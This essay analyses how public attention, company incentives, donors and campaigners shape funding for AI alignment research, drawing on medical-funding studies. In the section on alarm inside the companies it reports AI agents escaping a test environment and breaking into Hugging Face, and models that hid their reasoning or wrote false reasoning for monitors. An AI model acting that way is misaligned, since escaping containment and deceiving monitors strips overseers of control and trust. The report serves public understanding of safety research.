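The topics with the least commercial support (safety by design, model organisms and safety among several AI systems) account for 3 of the 80 papers. Public attention could reduce research on model organisms in particular, or make companies less willing to publish it. If a company builds a deceptive AI system for study and publishes the result, newspapers may report only that it built a deceptive AI system. The research could also encourage stricter regulation, and a court might later treat it as proof that the company knew about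 a danger.

Anthropic did the research anyway, and its staff pioneered work on model organisms. This is some evidence that beliefs inside a company can outweigh its incentives, though Delaney and colleagues warned that such beliefs may weaken as more money is at stake. The ratings in the table are judgements and are not based on measurements.

Strauss and colleagues counted more broadly, including 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Such papers made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities', after adjusting for shared authorship. The companies' papers also had far more influence, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

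AI companies published few papers on the harms that people were complaining about, although we would expect many if public concern guided their research. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for several of these harms. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or false answers, compared with 6 percent of the universities'. The companies had about six papers on how AI influences people's behaviour. No paper in the sample studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although parents were already suing the companion service Character.AI. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and the data end before the 2026 campaigns made children's use of chatbots a political issue, but the gap between the public's complaints and the companies' research is still large.

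Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with catastrophes that a model might cause by itself. They regard this preoccupation as a distortion, but it has helped alignment research, because the people who share it wanted the research done before customers or voters asked for it.

### Grants to outside researchers

Companies' grants to outside researchers follow public attention in 2023 more closely than their internal spending does. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Part of the money came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. That December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, launched $10 million of "fast grants" for research on aligning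 superhuman systems. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and applicants needed no experience in alignment.

The timing suggests that companies wanted something to announce while governments were watching, though the fast grants also came out with the Superalignment team's research paper and served the team's agenda. Either way, the sums were small. Together, the two programmes come to about an eighth of Coefficient Giving's later grant to Resolution, and some of the $20 million was philanthropic money. They cost the companies much less than actually setting aside a fifth of their chips would have. OpenAI was inviting outsiders to apply for money to work on the same problem as its own team while that team was short of computing power.

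Later company grants look more like part of the business. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, offered researchers grants of up to $50,000 each (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants are credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, so they cost it less than the same amount in cash and bring in users. Two hundred of the largest grants would total $10 million.

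The company had just released two models whose weights anyone could download and modify, and most of the research it proposed concerns the risks of such releases. One project would look for safeguards that survive further training by someone who wants to remove them. Others address central alignment problems, such as predicting when a model will start reward hacking, or finding out why training a model on a narrow bad task can make it misbehave in other areas. The model releases explain the grants at least as well as the Hugging Face hack does, which happened a month before the grants.

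OpenAI contributed to Britain's Alignment Project in early 2026, when fears of losing control of AI were less prominent. The OpenAI Foundation has made much larger grants, but they don't come from the company's research budget.

### Alarm inside the companies in 2026

Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would gain an immediate reason to study power-seeking if their systems began to seek power. Something close to that happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

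Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models in August because of security and alignment concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company paused some of its most advanced training and that its new safety monitoring required about 20 percent more computing. The figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but monitoring uses 20 units of computing for every 100 units of the work being monitored, or about 17 percent of the combined total.

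Here OpenAI did spend a lot on safety, because it had to prevent a repeat of an operational failure. But the money went to monitoring, a safeguard that watches a model for signs of escape. The Superalignment team was trying to find out how to build models that wouldn't attempt to escape. A company under pressure can spend heavily on safeguards while its long-term research stays short of chips.

Anthropic saw no need for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same public worry, which suggests that general attention to AI wasn't enough to stop a training run. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic had also had security incidents and OpenAI was getting most of the bad press.

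OpenAI's safety staff were in some disorder at the time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former leader of AI safety teams and Achiam, the chief futurist. They left even though public attention was high and the technical problem was obvious. The article also cites a *Wired* report that the teams handling alignment for the most powerful models went through a messy reorganisation.

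By November the alarm had spread well beyond safety teams. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, those models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared executives would choose profit over safety.

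OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Employees have some power that the public lacks. They know what the models do before anyone else, they are hard to replace, and a company can't train its next model if enough of them refuse. When OpenAI's staff rebelled against Altman's dismissal in 2023, he was reinstated. But in 2024 at least eight safety researchers left, including Sutskever and Leike, and OpenAI closed the team those two had led anyway. Staff pressure seems to work when most of the staff agree, and until recently employees worried about alignment were a small minority.

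Mills's sources still disagree about the remedy. Some think researchers can fix the problem, which is an argument for more alignment research. Others want to keep the best models inside the company, or to stop training new ones. A company that took the last group's advice might become much safer without spending more on alignment.

Alarm inside the companies probably shaped their safety decisions in late 2026 more than public opinion did. Voters were mostly thinking about jobs and electricity bills, while the companies cited the same concerns as their own researchers. But the two pressures are connected, because employees talk to journalists partly to strengthen their position through publicity, and they have taken risks to do so. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising the company. After the terms became public, Altman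 promised to change them.

OpenAI has also begun a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, describes the arrangements, which include discussions with employees and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors could find problems that outsiders counting papers would miss. But because their task is to examine models and safeguards, even a thorough assessment might not reveal to the public what share of OpenAI's chips goes to alignment research.

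## What funders, researchers and campaigners say about advocacy

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, a year after its first grant in the field, it treated the recent publicity more as a problem than as a reason for the decision. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky applied the funder's three usual tests: how important a problem is, how much others neglect it, and whether useful work on it is possible. Karnofsky saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution within 20 years, and thought too few people were working on the risks "despite recent media attention". The third test had long been the main obstacle, but conversations about open technical problems, and the chance that powerful AI was only two decades away, eventually convinced him that useful work was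 possible.

The publicity of 2014 and 2015 did affect one part of the plan, by giving Karnofsky a reason to fund policy analysis, which isn't alignment research. He thought the publicity had made premature regulation "a live risk", so he wanted to support institutions that could analyse whether governments should intervene, even if they only argued against intervention. The attention may also have helped research indirectly, since Karnofsky noticed how many strong academics had applied for the grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

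Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from early 2025, offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Its two stated motives were to keep AI systems of roughly human ability under control and to find methods that would still work on far more capable ones, neither of which involves public opinion. In its annual review that March, Open Philanthropy called progress on policy in 2024 disappointing but said technical research was "increasingly fruitful", partly because better models let researchers test old predictions about misbehaviour. It also admitted that it had expanded its technical grants too slowly. It had been disappointed by earlier grants, had failed to find a senior outsider to run the programme, and had been slow to notice that AI progress was making the research more useful.

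In October 2025, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an appeal to other donors, attributed increases in both the number of qualified researchers and the political appetite for advocacy to AI progress, as the common-cause explanation does.

| | AI progress | People and projects to fund | Neglect by others | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry, 2015–16 | A reason | Few projects were ready | A reason | Mostly a danger |
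| Call for proposals, 2025 | The main reason | Newcomers welcome | Not among the motives | Not among the motives |
| Appeal to donors, October 2025 | A reason | More researchers than before | A reason | Political appetite, as a result of AI progress |

In 2026, Coefficient Giving encouraged grantees to consider how they could spend more, for example on computing power and higher salaries. Its main reasons for expanding were AI progress and the prospect of new donors.

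### Giving where others don't

A donor who looks for neglected problems should give less to a field when others start funding it. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that an extra dollar does twice as much good in a field with half the money, so this effect could be strong.

On that assumption, if the field's total funding is *F*, an extra dollar does *k*/*F* of good, where *k* is larger when there is more useful work to pay for. If the donor keeps giving until an extra dollar does only *b*, the least good it will accept, then *k*/*F* = *b*, and the total is *F* = *k*/*b* whatever anyone else gives. If other donors give *O*, this donor gives *k*/*b* − *O*, so each dollar from them replaces one of its own.

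In this invented example, in millions of dollars, *k*/*b* starts at 100.

| | Quiet year | Publicity brings other donors | Publicity also brings good researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other donors | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| This donor | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 130 |

In the middle column, publicity has brought in $40 million from other people, but the total hasn't changed. This donor has halved its grants, so a chart of its grants against news coverage would slope downwards. In the last column the total rises, but only because new researchers have increased *k* by 30 percent. Better AI models could also increase *k* without any publicity.

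In practice, other donors' money can also attract Open Philanthropy's. In its October 2025 appeal, Open Philanthropy explained that many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. It also estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. With a gap that large, a donor could still call AI safety neglected after several more bursts of publicity. The arithmetic above should matter more once the field has nearly all the money it can use.

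### When a donor withdraws

Unwelcome publicity can also make a donor leave. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and less than 10 percent of any one programme. It said it had been working on too many things, and its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" on. The announcement doesn't list the areas or mention reputation.

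Dustin Moskovitz wrote of the grantees, in the online discussion under *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise." One of the areas was research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Moskovitz thought it encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, and that this did the whole movement some harm.

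Moskovitz thinks that giving the money through an independent body wouldn't have helped, because critics would still blame the original donor. In San Francisco, people associated him and his wife with a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant, made for unrelated work, to a group that later supported the attorney.

But Moskovitz rejected the idea that the decision came down to bad press. He called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all scarcer than money. One commenter observed that most of the hostile coverage had been about work that Good Ventures was going to keep funding, especially on AI risk. This supports Moskovitz's account, because a donor who only wanted to avoid bad press would have dropped AI safety early, whereas he wanted to give it more of the couple's time.

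Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought the damage went beyond the list of areas. Habryka described the new policy as closer to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, and said it excluded Lightcone even though Lightcone works on AI safety. People who depend on the same donor might then avoid odd ideas without anyone telling them to. Moskovitz acknowledged a chilling effect but said it wasn't the aim.

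Part of the withdrawal was temporary. According to an October 2025 update, Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Ordinary alignment research doesn't seem to have lost money during this episode.

### MIRI's change of mission

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known case of an alignment organisation that turned to campaigning. Its chief executive explains the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). MIRI started an engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". MIRI began scaling back its research around then, and in 2022 it spent less than in any other year from 2019 to 2024.

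The events of 2023 then changed MIRI's view of what to do instead. GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which left less time for a technical solution, and the public was more receptive to warnings about extinction than they had expected. An article by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

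Public attention didn't cause MIRI's cuts to its alignment research, which came more than two years earlier, but it does seem to have determined what replaced that research. With less public attention in 2023, MIRI might have looked for another research programme or shrunk.

MIRI's shift to campaigning also tested whether public attention brings in money. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) didn't know whether the donors who had funded its research would fund campaigning too, though it thought growing interest in extinction might make money easier to find. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and millions of people watched their interviews. MIRI (2025) then held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure a $1.6 million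 matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total was about $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target.

So a bestseller did not bring in a large amount of donations. But MIRI has no recent fundraiser to compare this one with, and the money was for communications and policy work. Donors who wanted to support alignment research had better options elsewhere.

### Can research succeed without public pressure?

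MIRI campaigns because it believes that alignment research is going far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe, and that only governments can give researchers enough time, by stopping the development of the most powerful systems. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says that ordinary political bargaining would weaken a law like this into an ineffective compromise, so policymakers have to understand the danger for themselves. MIRI also wants to reach the public, because elected politicians like to please their constituents.

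MIRI's claim is about whether research will succeed and has very little to do with who will pay for it. In MIRI's view, alignment researchers could run out of time even if they had all the money they wanted.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter called for laboratories to use a six-month pause to agree on safety rules, and for governments to fund technical safety research, among other things. PauseAI, a protest group, wants to halt the training of the most powerful systems until developers know how to make them safe. Somebody would have to do alignment research during that halt, so campaigns of this kind depend on the research at least as much as it depends on them.

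The best reply to MIRI's argument is a dissent included in Bourgon's update, from a MIRI colleague who thought research was the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term. The colleague expected government science advisers, regulators and managers at AI companies to respond better to technical evidence, ideally from experiments, than to philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Regulators would also need scientifically sound ways to measure safety, which someone has to develop. A campaigner could answer that good measurements are of little use to a government that doesn't want to act. The disagreement is mostly about whether political will or technical knowledge will be lacking when both are needed.

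### Can campaigning harm research?

In 2016, Karnofsky worried that attempts to raise the profile of AI risk would lead to distorted news coverage, that this would lead to bad regulation, and that the regulation would make AI researchers hostile to the subject. Around that time, Open Philanthropy asked 35 researchers for a conversation, making a special effort to find critics, and spoke to 25. Fewer were strongly sceptical than it had expected, although a few prominent people who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk.

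The 2023 campaigns were a much harder test of whether advocacy turns machine-learning researchers against safety. Safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled the next year. It should have fallen if the campaigns had turned most researchers against safety. Some may well have been put off, but many more joined in.

The fear of politics turning partisan has more evidence behind it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say it is crucial to keep bipartisan support possible in the US. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy admits that its chief executive hadn't predicted such an organised lobby against safety rules, and wonders whether safety advocates made "avoidable oversteps". It says the first version of California's vetoed bill provoked at least some influential opponents. It also regrets the opposition from supporters of openly available models, which it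 thinks a different approach might have avoided.

According to the same review, however, some of this opposition was easily explained by the money at stake in AI and the lack of large public harms so far. The backlash hit legislation, while Open Philanthropy was increasing its technical grants. A campaign can apparently go badly in politics without reducing research funding, at least while a private donor is paying. Government grants would be more exposed to a backlash.

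MIRI heard advice to be more diplomatic but decided against it. In its communications strategy, MIRI says that plenty of other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something milder in public.

Critics also worry that campaigns take money and people away from research. MIRI is a fair example of money moving away from research. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021, when technical research was still its main focus, let it go six years without a fundraiser, and it spent some of that money on communications. Its 2026 budget set aside $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, and most of its research is now about governance. It still supports a small amount of alignment work.

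MIRI's communications team grew from two members at the start of 2024 to about seven by the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. One commenter on Bourgon's update was more concerned about people outside MIRI, and predicted that MIRI would fail in politics but "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". Two years later, most applicants to the MATS fellowship still wanted to run experiments on models.

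Another commenter argued that movements which grow by seeking converts drift from their original purpose, and preferred quality to numbers. Training programmes have so far dealt with this by staying very selective, but that protects only the programmes. Donors and conferences still have to sort through whatever else the publicity brings in.

### Does technical research run on its own support?

Open Philanthropy's account of 2025 comes closest to saying that technical research can manage without public attention. The models had become good enough to make experiments worthwhile, the donors already had the money and the motive to fund them, and neither condition depended on voters.

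One objection is that somebody first had to persuade those donors. Habryka argued that institutions like MIRI, LessWrong and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with their interest in strange and neglected questions, played a major part in bringing in donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Moskovitz thought these donors would probably have come in even without Open Philanthropy's support for such work, and that a different approach could have attracted a much larger coalition.

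Habryka was defending the kind of work that Lightcone does, so he isn't a neutral source. But his account fits a worry Karnofsky admitted in 2016, that Open Philanthropy's views came from an "echo chamber" of close technical advisers and people in the effective altruism movement. Both describe a small circle of people convincing one another, years before most voters had heard of the problem. If they are right, alignment research depended on persuading a few dozen people with unusual interests and, in some cases, a great deal of money, rather than the public.

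### How far to trust these accounts

Documents written before a decision was made are better evidence of why people made it than later accounts, which often make their reasons seem clearer than they were. In 2025 Open Philanthropy called its early judgement about AI "very prescient in hindsight", but Karnofsky expressed many doubts in his essay from the time, including that any work on such a distant technology might be futile.

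The audience for these claims matters too. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that policymakers' appetite for AI safety had fallen in 2024, and seven months later it told potential donors that AI progress had increased political appetite for advocacy. Both could be true, since they may refer to different periods. But Open Philanthropy was asking for money in the later article, where it also told readers that their gifts could do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' next grants. Likewise, MIRI reported in an appeal for $6 million that members of Congress had said its book influenced their thinking.

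Admissions of failure are usually more believable than other claims. Open Philanthropy gained nothing obvious by saying that it had spent too slowly. MIRI's assessment of its own research is harder to judge. Soares wrote it before MIRI turned to campaigning, but it later became part of the argument for doing so.

Criticism can also make donors less willing to explain their decisions. Moskovitz declined to go through specific decisions in the forum discussion because every detail gave people something else to attack, and he chose to be "less legible instead". Someone who read only Good Ventures' official statement would conclude that reputation had nothing to do with its decision.

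## Statistical studies of attention, lobbying and money in other sciences

Alignment research has a few large funders and has been through only one or two big surges of public attention, which is too little data to estimate statistically how attention affects it. Medicine has hundreds of diseases, some with powerful lobbies and some with none, so researchers can compare them without relying on what funders say about their own motives. Other studies cover thousands of newspaper stories, grant applications and changes of research topic. It is hard to judge how much of this evidence applies to alignment research, which has no patients.

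### Fifty-three diseases over nineteen years

*Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, covers US government research spending on 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, including several cancers, influenza and diabetes. Most medical research money comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but Best also counted a programme in the Department of Defense. To measure advocacy, she used charities' tax records and disease advocates' testimony to Congress.

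The number of large disease charities grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003. Diseases with strong organisations received millions of dollars more over the period than diseases with weak ones, according to Medical Xpress's *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012). A few million dollars is very little to the NIH, which was spending nearly $30 billion a year by the early 2010s, but Open Philanthropy's first year of AI safety grants came to only $1.2 million.

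Advocates also changed how the government divided money among diseases they had not campaigned for. Activists protested against the weak early response to AIDS, which eventually received more research money than any other disease. Campaigners for other diseases then complained that theirs received fewer "dollars per death". Politicians pressed the NIH to match its spending more closely to the number of deaths from each disease, although its officials preferred to decide on scientific grounds.

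Politicians used to think of research money as going to the scientists with the best case, for the benefit of everyone. They came to think of it as going to particular patients, so it began to matter how deserving those patients seemed. Lung cancer and liver disease lost out because of stigma, and pancreatic cancer because its patients often die before they can tell their stories.

Alignment has even fewer people who can lobby for it from experience than pancreatic cancer does. The people whom a future misaligned system might harm can't testify to Congress about that harm, and most of them don't know they belong to such a group. The closest equivalent to a patient lobby in AI is probably the parents who sued over companion chatbots, but they sued over products already on sale.

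A measure like dollars per death would also justify almost no funding for alignment. Another ratio, such as the comparison with climate funding in Open Philanthropy's 2025 appeal, might help more. But that appeal was aimed at a few wealthy people, whereas disease campaigners could lobby a legislature that could put pressure on the agency paying for the research.

### Did some diseases win at others' expense?

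Best noted at the time that the NIH's budget had been growing rapidly during the period studied, and wondered whether campaigners would compete harder once it levelled off. But coverage of Best's article made disease funding sound like a contest with winners and losers. The Society Pages, a sociology site, also pointed out that stigmatised diseases received less.

*Budget Battles* (Best 2019), a chapter of a later book, reports that disease lobbying rarely became zero-sum. The diseases with the best-organised patients secured huge increases, but campaigns succeeded most when the whole medical research budget was growing. When medical research competed with other federal programmes, it tended to beat those that redistributed money or caused political fights.

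Both accounts can be true, because a disease's share of the budget can shrink while its funding grows. In this invented example, only disease A has a lobby.

| | Total budget ($ million) | Disease A | Disease B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After, with a growing budget | 200 | 130 | 70 | 35% |
| After, with a flat budget | 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% |

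Disease B's share drops to 35 percent in both cases, but its funding rises by $20 million if the budget grows and falls by $15 million if the budget stays flat. A study that measured only shares would record a loss for B in both cases.

AI safety philanthropy in 2026 resembles the case of a growing budget. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than twice as much as the year before, so a campaign about children's chatbots or AI-designed viruses could raise money for those problems without taking any from alignment. The US National Science Foundation was in a worse position in 2025 than a funder with a flat budget, so lobbying it for alignment grants that year would have meant asking it to take money from another science.

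Alignment research may share some of the popularity of cures. It has few rich opponents, unlike laws that restrict AI companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended work on interpretability and control while the administration was narrowing its safety institute's remit. Governments may therefore find it easier to respond to public worry with research grants than with rules, much as Congress found cures easier to support than redistribution.

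### From lobbying to a grant

Best's results don't show how a campaign reaches the scientists who do the work. Hegde and Sampat, in *Can private money buy public science*, traced that route for 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. It has three steps:

1. A patient group pays lobbyists, who talk to members of Congress.
2. Congress adds a "soft earmark" for the disease. This is a passage in the report accompanying a spending bill that urges the NIH to support research on it, without requiring the agency to spend anything.
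3. The NIH invites proposals in that area of research and funds some of them.

Hegde and Sampat analyzed 9,550 observations, each covering one disease in one year. They compared each disease with itself at other times, which removes fixed differences between diseases. They also removed changes that affected all diseases in the same year, and controlled for deaths, scientific publications and earlier grants.

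In the table, a larger number means a stronger link, but the first row is in different units from the others. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors, and a range that includes zero means there may be no link.

| Link | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying to soft earmarks a year later | 0.246 | 0.02 to 0.47 |
| Earmarks to grants the NIH had invited | 0.165 | 0.05 to 0.28 |
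| Earmarks to grants for scientists' own ideas | 0.047 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Lobbying to all grants, with earmarks held constant | −0.004 | −0.11 to 0.10 |

The first estimate implies that when a disease's lobbying spending doubled, it got about 0.17 more earmarks the next year, or roughly one more for every six such diseases. The range is wide, partly because only about 50 organisations lobbied, so most of the 955 diseases probably had nobody lobbying for them. But the estimate was similar in each year from 1999 to 2008. Earlier grants also did not predict earmarks, which counts against the idea that well-funded scientists had prompted Congress.

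The last row suggests that lobbying influenced the NIH only through Congress. The difference between the two kinds of grant is less certain than it looks, because their ranges overlap.

NYU Stern's press release *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect of lobbying and earmarks at 3 to 15 percent of the NIH's new spending on rare diseases. The abstract of *Can Private Money Buy Public Science* reports that earmarks were related only to special grant programmes aimed at particular diseases, which make up less than a third of the NIH's grants.

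Lobbying was more effective when it came with a scientific advance or a rise in deaths, so Hegde and Sampat think lobbyists may have been passing on useful information. This pattern could also reflect a common cause, since a discovery can give scientists something to study and lobbyists something to tell Congress. In 1999, for example, geneticists found the mutation behind Rett syndrome, a severe disorder of brain development, and the number of papers on it rose from 54 in 2000 to 122 in 2001. Adjusting for the number of papers removes only part of this problem.

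The NIH also dilutes what Congress asks for. After the 2016 Zika epidemic, Congress named the virus in its spending report. The NIH invited proposals for a Zika vaccine, but as part of a much broader call covering many dangerous viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. British ministers similarly gave their AI institute money for several problems, and the institute decides how much goes to alignment.

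The British Alignment Project and the US National Science Foundation's safe-learning programme both called for proposals in a chosen area, and Congress seems able to influence this kind of funding at the NIH. Ordinary university grants, for which scientists propose their own topics, would probably respond less. NIH grants awarded through calls for proposals were about twice as large on average as ordinary ones ($2.1 million against $0.96 million) and paid for research centres more often (5.9 percent against 1.8 percent). If that is also true of AI, political attention could create lasting institutions even though it affects only a small part of the budget.

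The 3 to 15 percent figure is harder to apply to AI safety. It would amount to $4 million to $22 million of the roughly $145 million a year that governments were spending on AI safety by 2025, or at most 6 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed that year. But Hegde and Sampat measured how lobbying affects the way an existing agency's budget is divided, not whether public alarm can create an agency. The second effect has been much larger in AI safety so far, because most of the government money pays for institutes that did not exist in 2022.

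### Do journals follow the newspapers?

Public attention might also influence scientists directly, without lobbying or grants. Leidecker-Sandmann, Koppers and Lehmkuhl looked for this effect in *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals* (2023). They took 983 papers from 2014 to 2018 that at least 100 online news sites had mentioned. For each one, they searched the medical database PubMed for other papers on similar subjects, and compared the two years before the publicized paper with the two years after it. They corrected for the growth of the database as a whole.

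Similar papers became more common in 59 percent of cases. The median increase was 21 percent, or about two papers, since a typical subject had only eleven similar papers before the news coverage. Within *Nature* and *Science*, research on the subjects of widely covered papers grew by a median of 12 percent, while research on the subjects of 4,824 papers that got little coverage fell by 15 percent.

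This may be because news coverage makes scientists and editors think a subject is important, which the researchers call the publicity effect. Or journalists and scientists may independently pick the same subjects because they judge importance in similar ways. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

The ten papers with the largest increases show why. All were from 2016 and about Zika, and research on their subjects grew 65- to 199-fold. The epidemic had given journalists and scientists the same reason to pay attention at the same time. Zika papers from 2017 and 2018, when the emergency had passed, were also among the ten with the largest falls.

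The measurement is also noisy. When the researchers checked PubMed's suggestions for two papers by hand, only about half fitted the subject. Such errors would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one.

AI safety in 2023 looks more like Zika than like a typical subject in this study. Safety preprints more than doubled that year and again the next, far above the study's median increase of 21 percent. ChatGPT may have prompted this growth, as the epidemic did for Zika research. But Zika research declined along with infections, while AI kept improving and safety papers kept increasing.

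In *Repercussions of media coverage on science*, a chapter from the same research programme, Lehmkuhl, Promies and Leidecker-Sandmann (2023) doubt that journalists could steer science much even if they wanted to. They estimate that only one or two of every 10,000 studies get concentrated attention from many news outlets. In an ordinary week, German outlets covered plenty of science, but about 90% of scientific events appeared in just one outlet, compared with 70 to 75% of events in politics, business and culture.

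The number of scientific events that appear in *K* outlets is roughly proportional to 1/*K*³. For every 1,000 events that appear in one outlet, about 125 appear in two and one appears in ten. Coverage of scientists is almost as uneven. In 2016, nearly 70 percent of Switzerland's professors were not named in the news, while 3 percent received half of all the mentions.

A scientist who chose topics to please journalists would therefore be unlikely to benefit. Lehmkuhl and colleagues accept that coverage may affect the few people and journals that reporters quote constantly, but think it implausible that coverage changes science as a whole.

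Their argument is strongest for ordinary research news, such as a new interpretability method that one technology site reports. It is weaker for the surge of coverage in 2023, when hundreds of outlets covered the same few warnings from the same few people. Lehmkuhl and colleagues found that one subject, COVID-19, turned individual scientists into stars. Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google suggests that AI risk may be another. The chapter also covers only journalists' influence on scientists, not their influence on donors, and a single article may be enough to reach a donor.

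### Public use and public funding

Another group of researchers measured public use of science by linking tens of millions of papers to the US government documents, news stories and patents that cite them. They also linked the papers to the grants that paid for them, divided science into 294 subfields, and asked whether the subfields that the public used most also received the most US funding per paper.

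The table gives the share of the variation in funding that each kind of use accounts for.

| How the public used the research | Share of variation in funding |
|---|---|
| Government documents | 16% |
| News stories | 27% |
| Patents | 38% |
| All three together | 65% |

The match is surprisingly close, given how many committees separate the public from decisions about research grants. It held when the researchers controlled for each subfield's size and broader field. Patents, a sign of commercial use, predicted funding best, and government documents predicted it worst.

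These figures compare subfields, mostly for papers from 2005 to 2014, so they can't show that a subfield gets more money when the public becomes more interested in it. The funding may come first, since well-funded subfields produce more findings worth reporting or patenting. Some subfields also need expensive trials or equipment, which raises funding per paper regardless of their popularity.

The importance of patents is consistent with AI companies' preference for alignment research that improves a product. But the pattern across 294 subfields averages over hundreds of funders, and a single donor in alignment can depart from it. For example, agent foundations research produced very little that anyone would patent, yet its main institute received a large anonymous gift in 2021.

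### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Even if public attention does bring in money, researchers still have to be willing to work on something new in exchange for it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how scientists trade money against staying close to their usual work. He used their responses to NIH requests for applications, which the agency publishes, with money set aside, when it wants research on a neglected subject. Every biomedical scientist can see these requests and decide whether to apply.

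Myers measured closeness with an algorithm that compares the words in a request with the words in a scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare terms. The requests also offered different amounts of money, so Myers could estimate how much more it takes to attract scientists whose earlier work is further from the request. The full model also includes how many competitors a scientist expects, because a large fund is less attractive when many others apply.

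A simplified version shows how this produces an estimate. Suppose the appeal of a request is

*a* × closeness + *b* × ln(money)

with closeness measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much scientists typically differ. If closeness falls by one standard deviation, the money must grow by a factor of *e*^(*a*/*b*) to keep the appeal the same.

Myers found a factor of about four, so *a*/*b* is ln 4, or 1.39. The abstract of an early version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the cost as an extra $1 million a year. Together these figures imply an increase from about $330,000 to $1.33 million. The published abstract states only that a small change of direction requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", but the online appendix repeats the fourfold figure. "In expectation" means that the chance of winning counts too, so both better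 odds and a larger grant should attract a scientist.

One standard deviation is a fairly small move. Myers gives the example of someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The possible next projects range from one standard deviation closer than average to one further away: a dengue vaccine, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. All three are still virology. If the simplified formula held for longer distances, a move of two standard deviations would cost sixteen times the money, and a move into another discipline would be unaffordable.

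In the raw data, too, closeness mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

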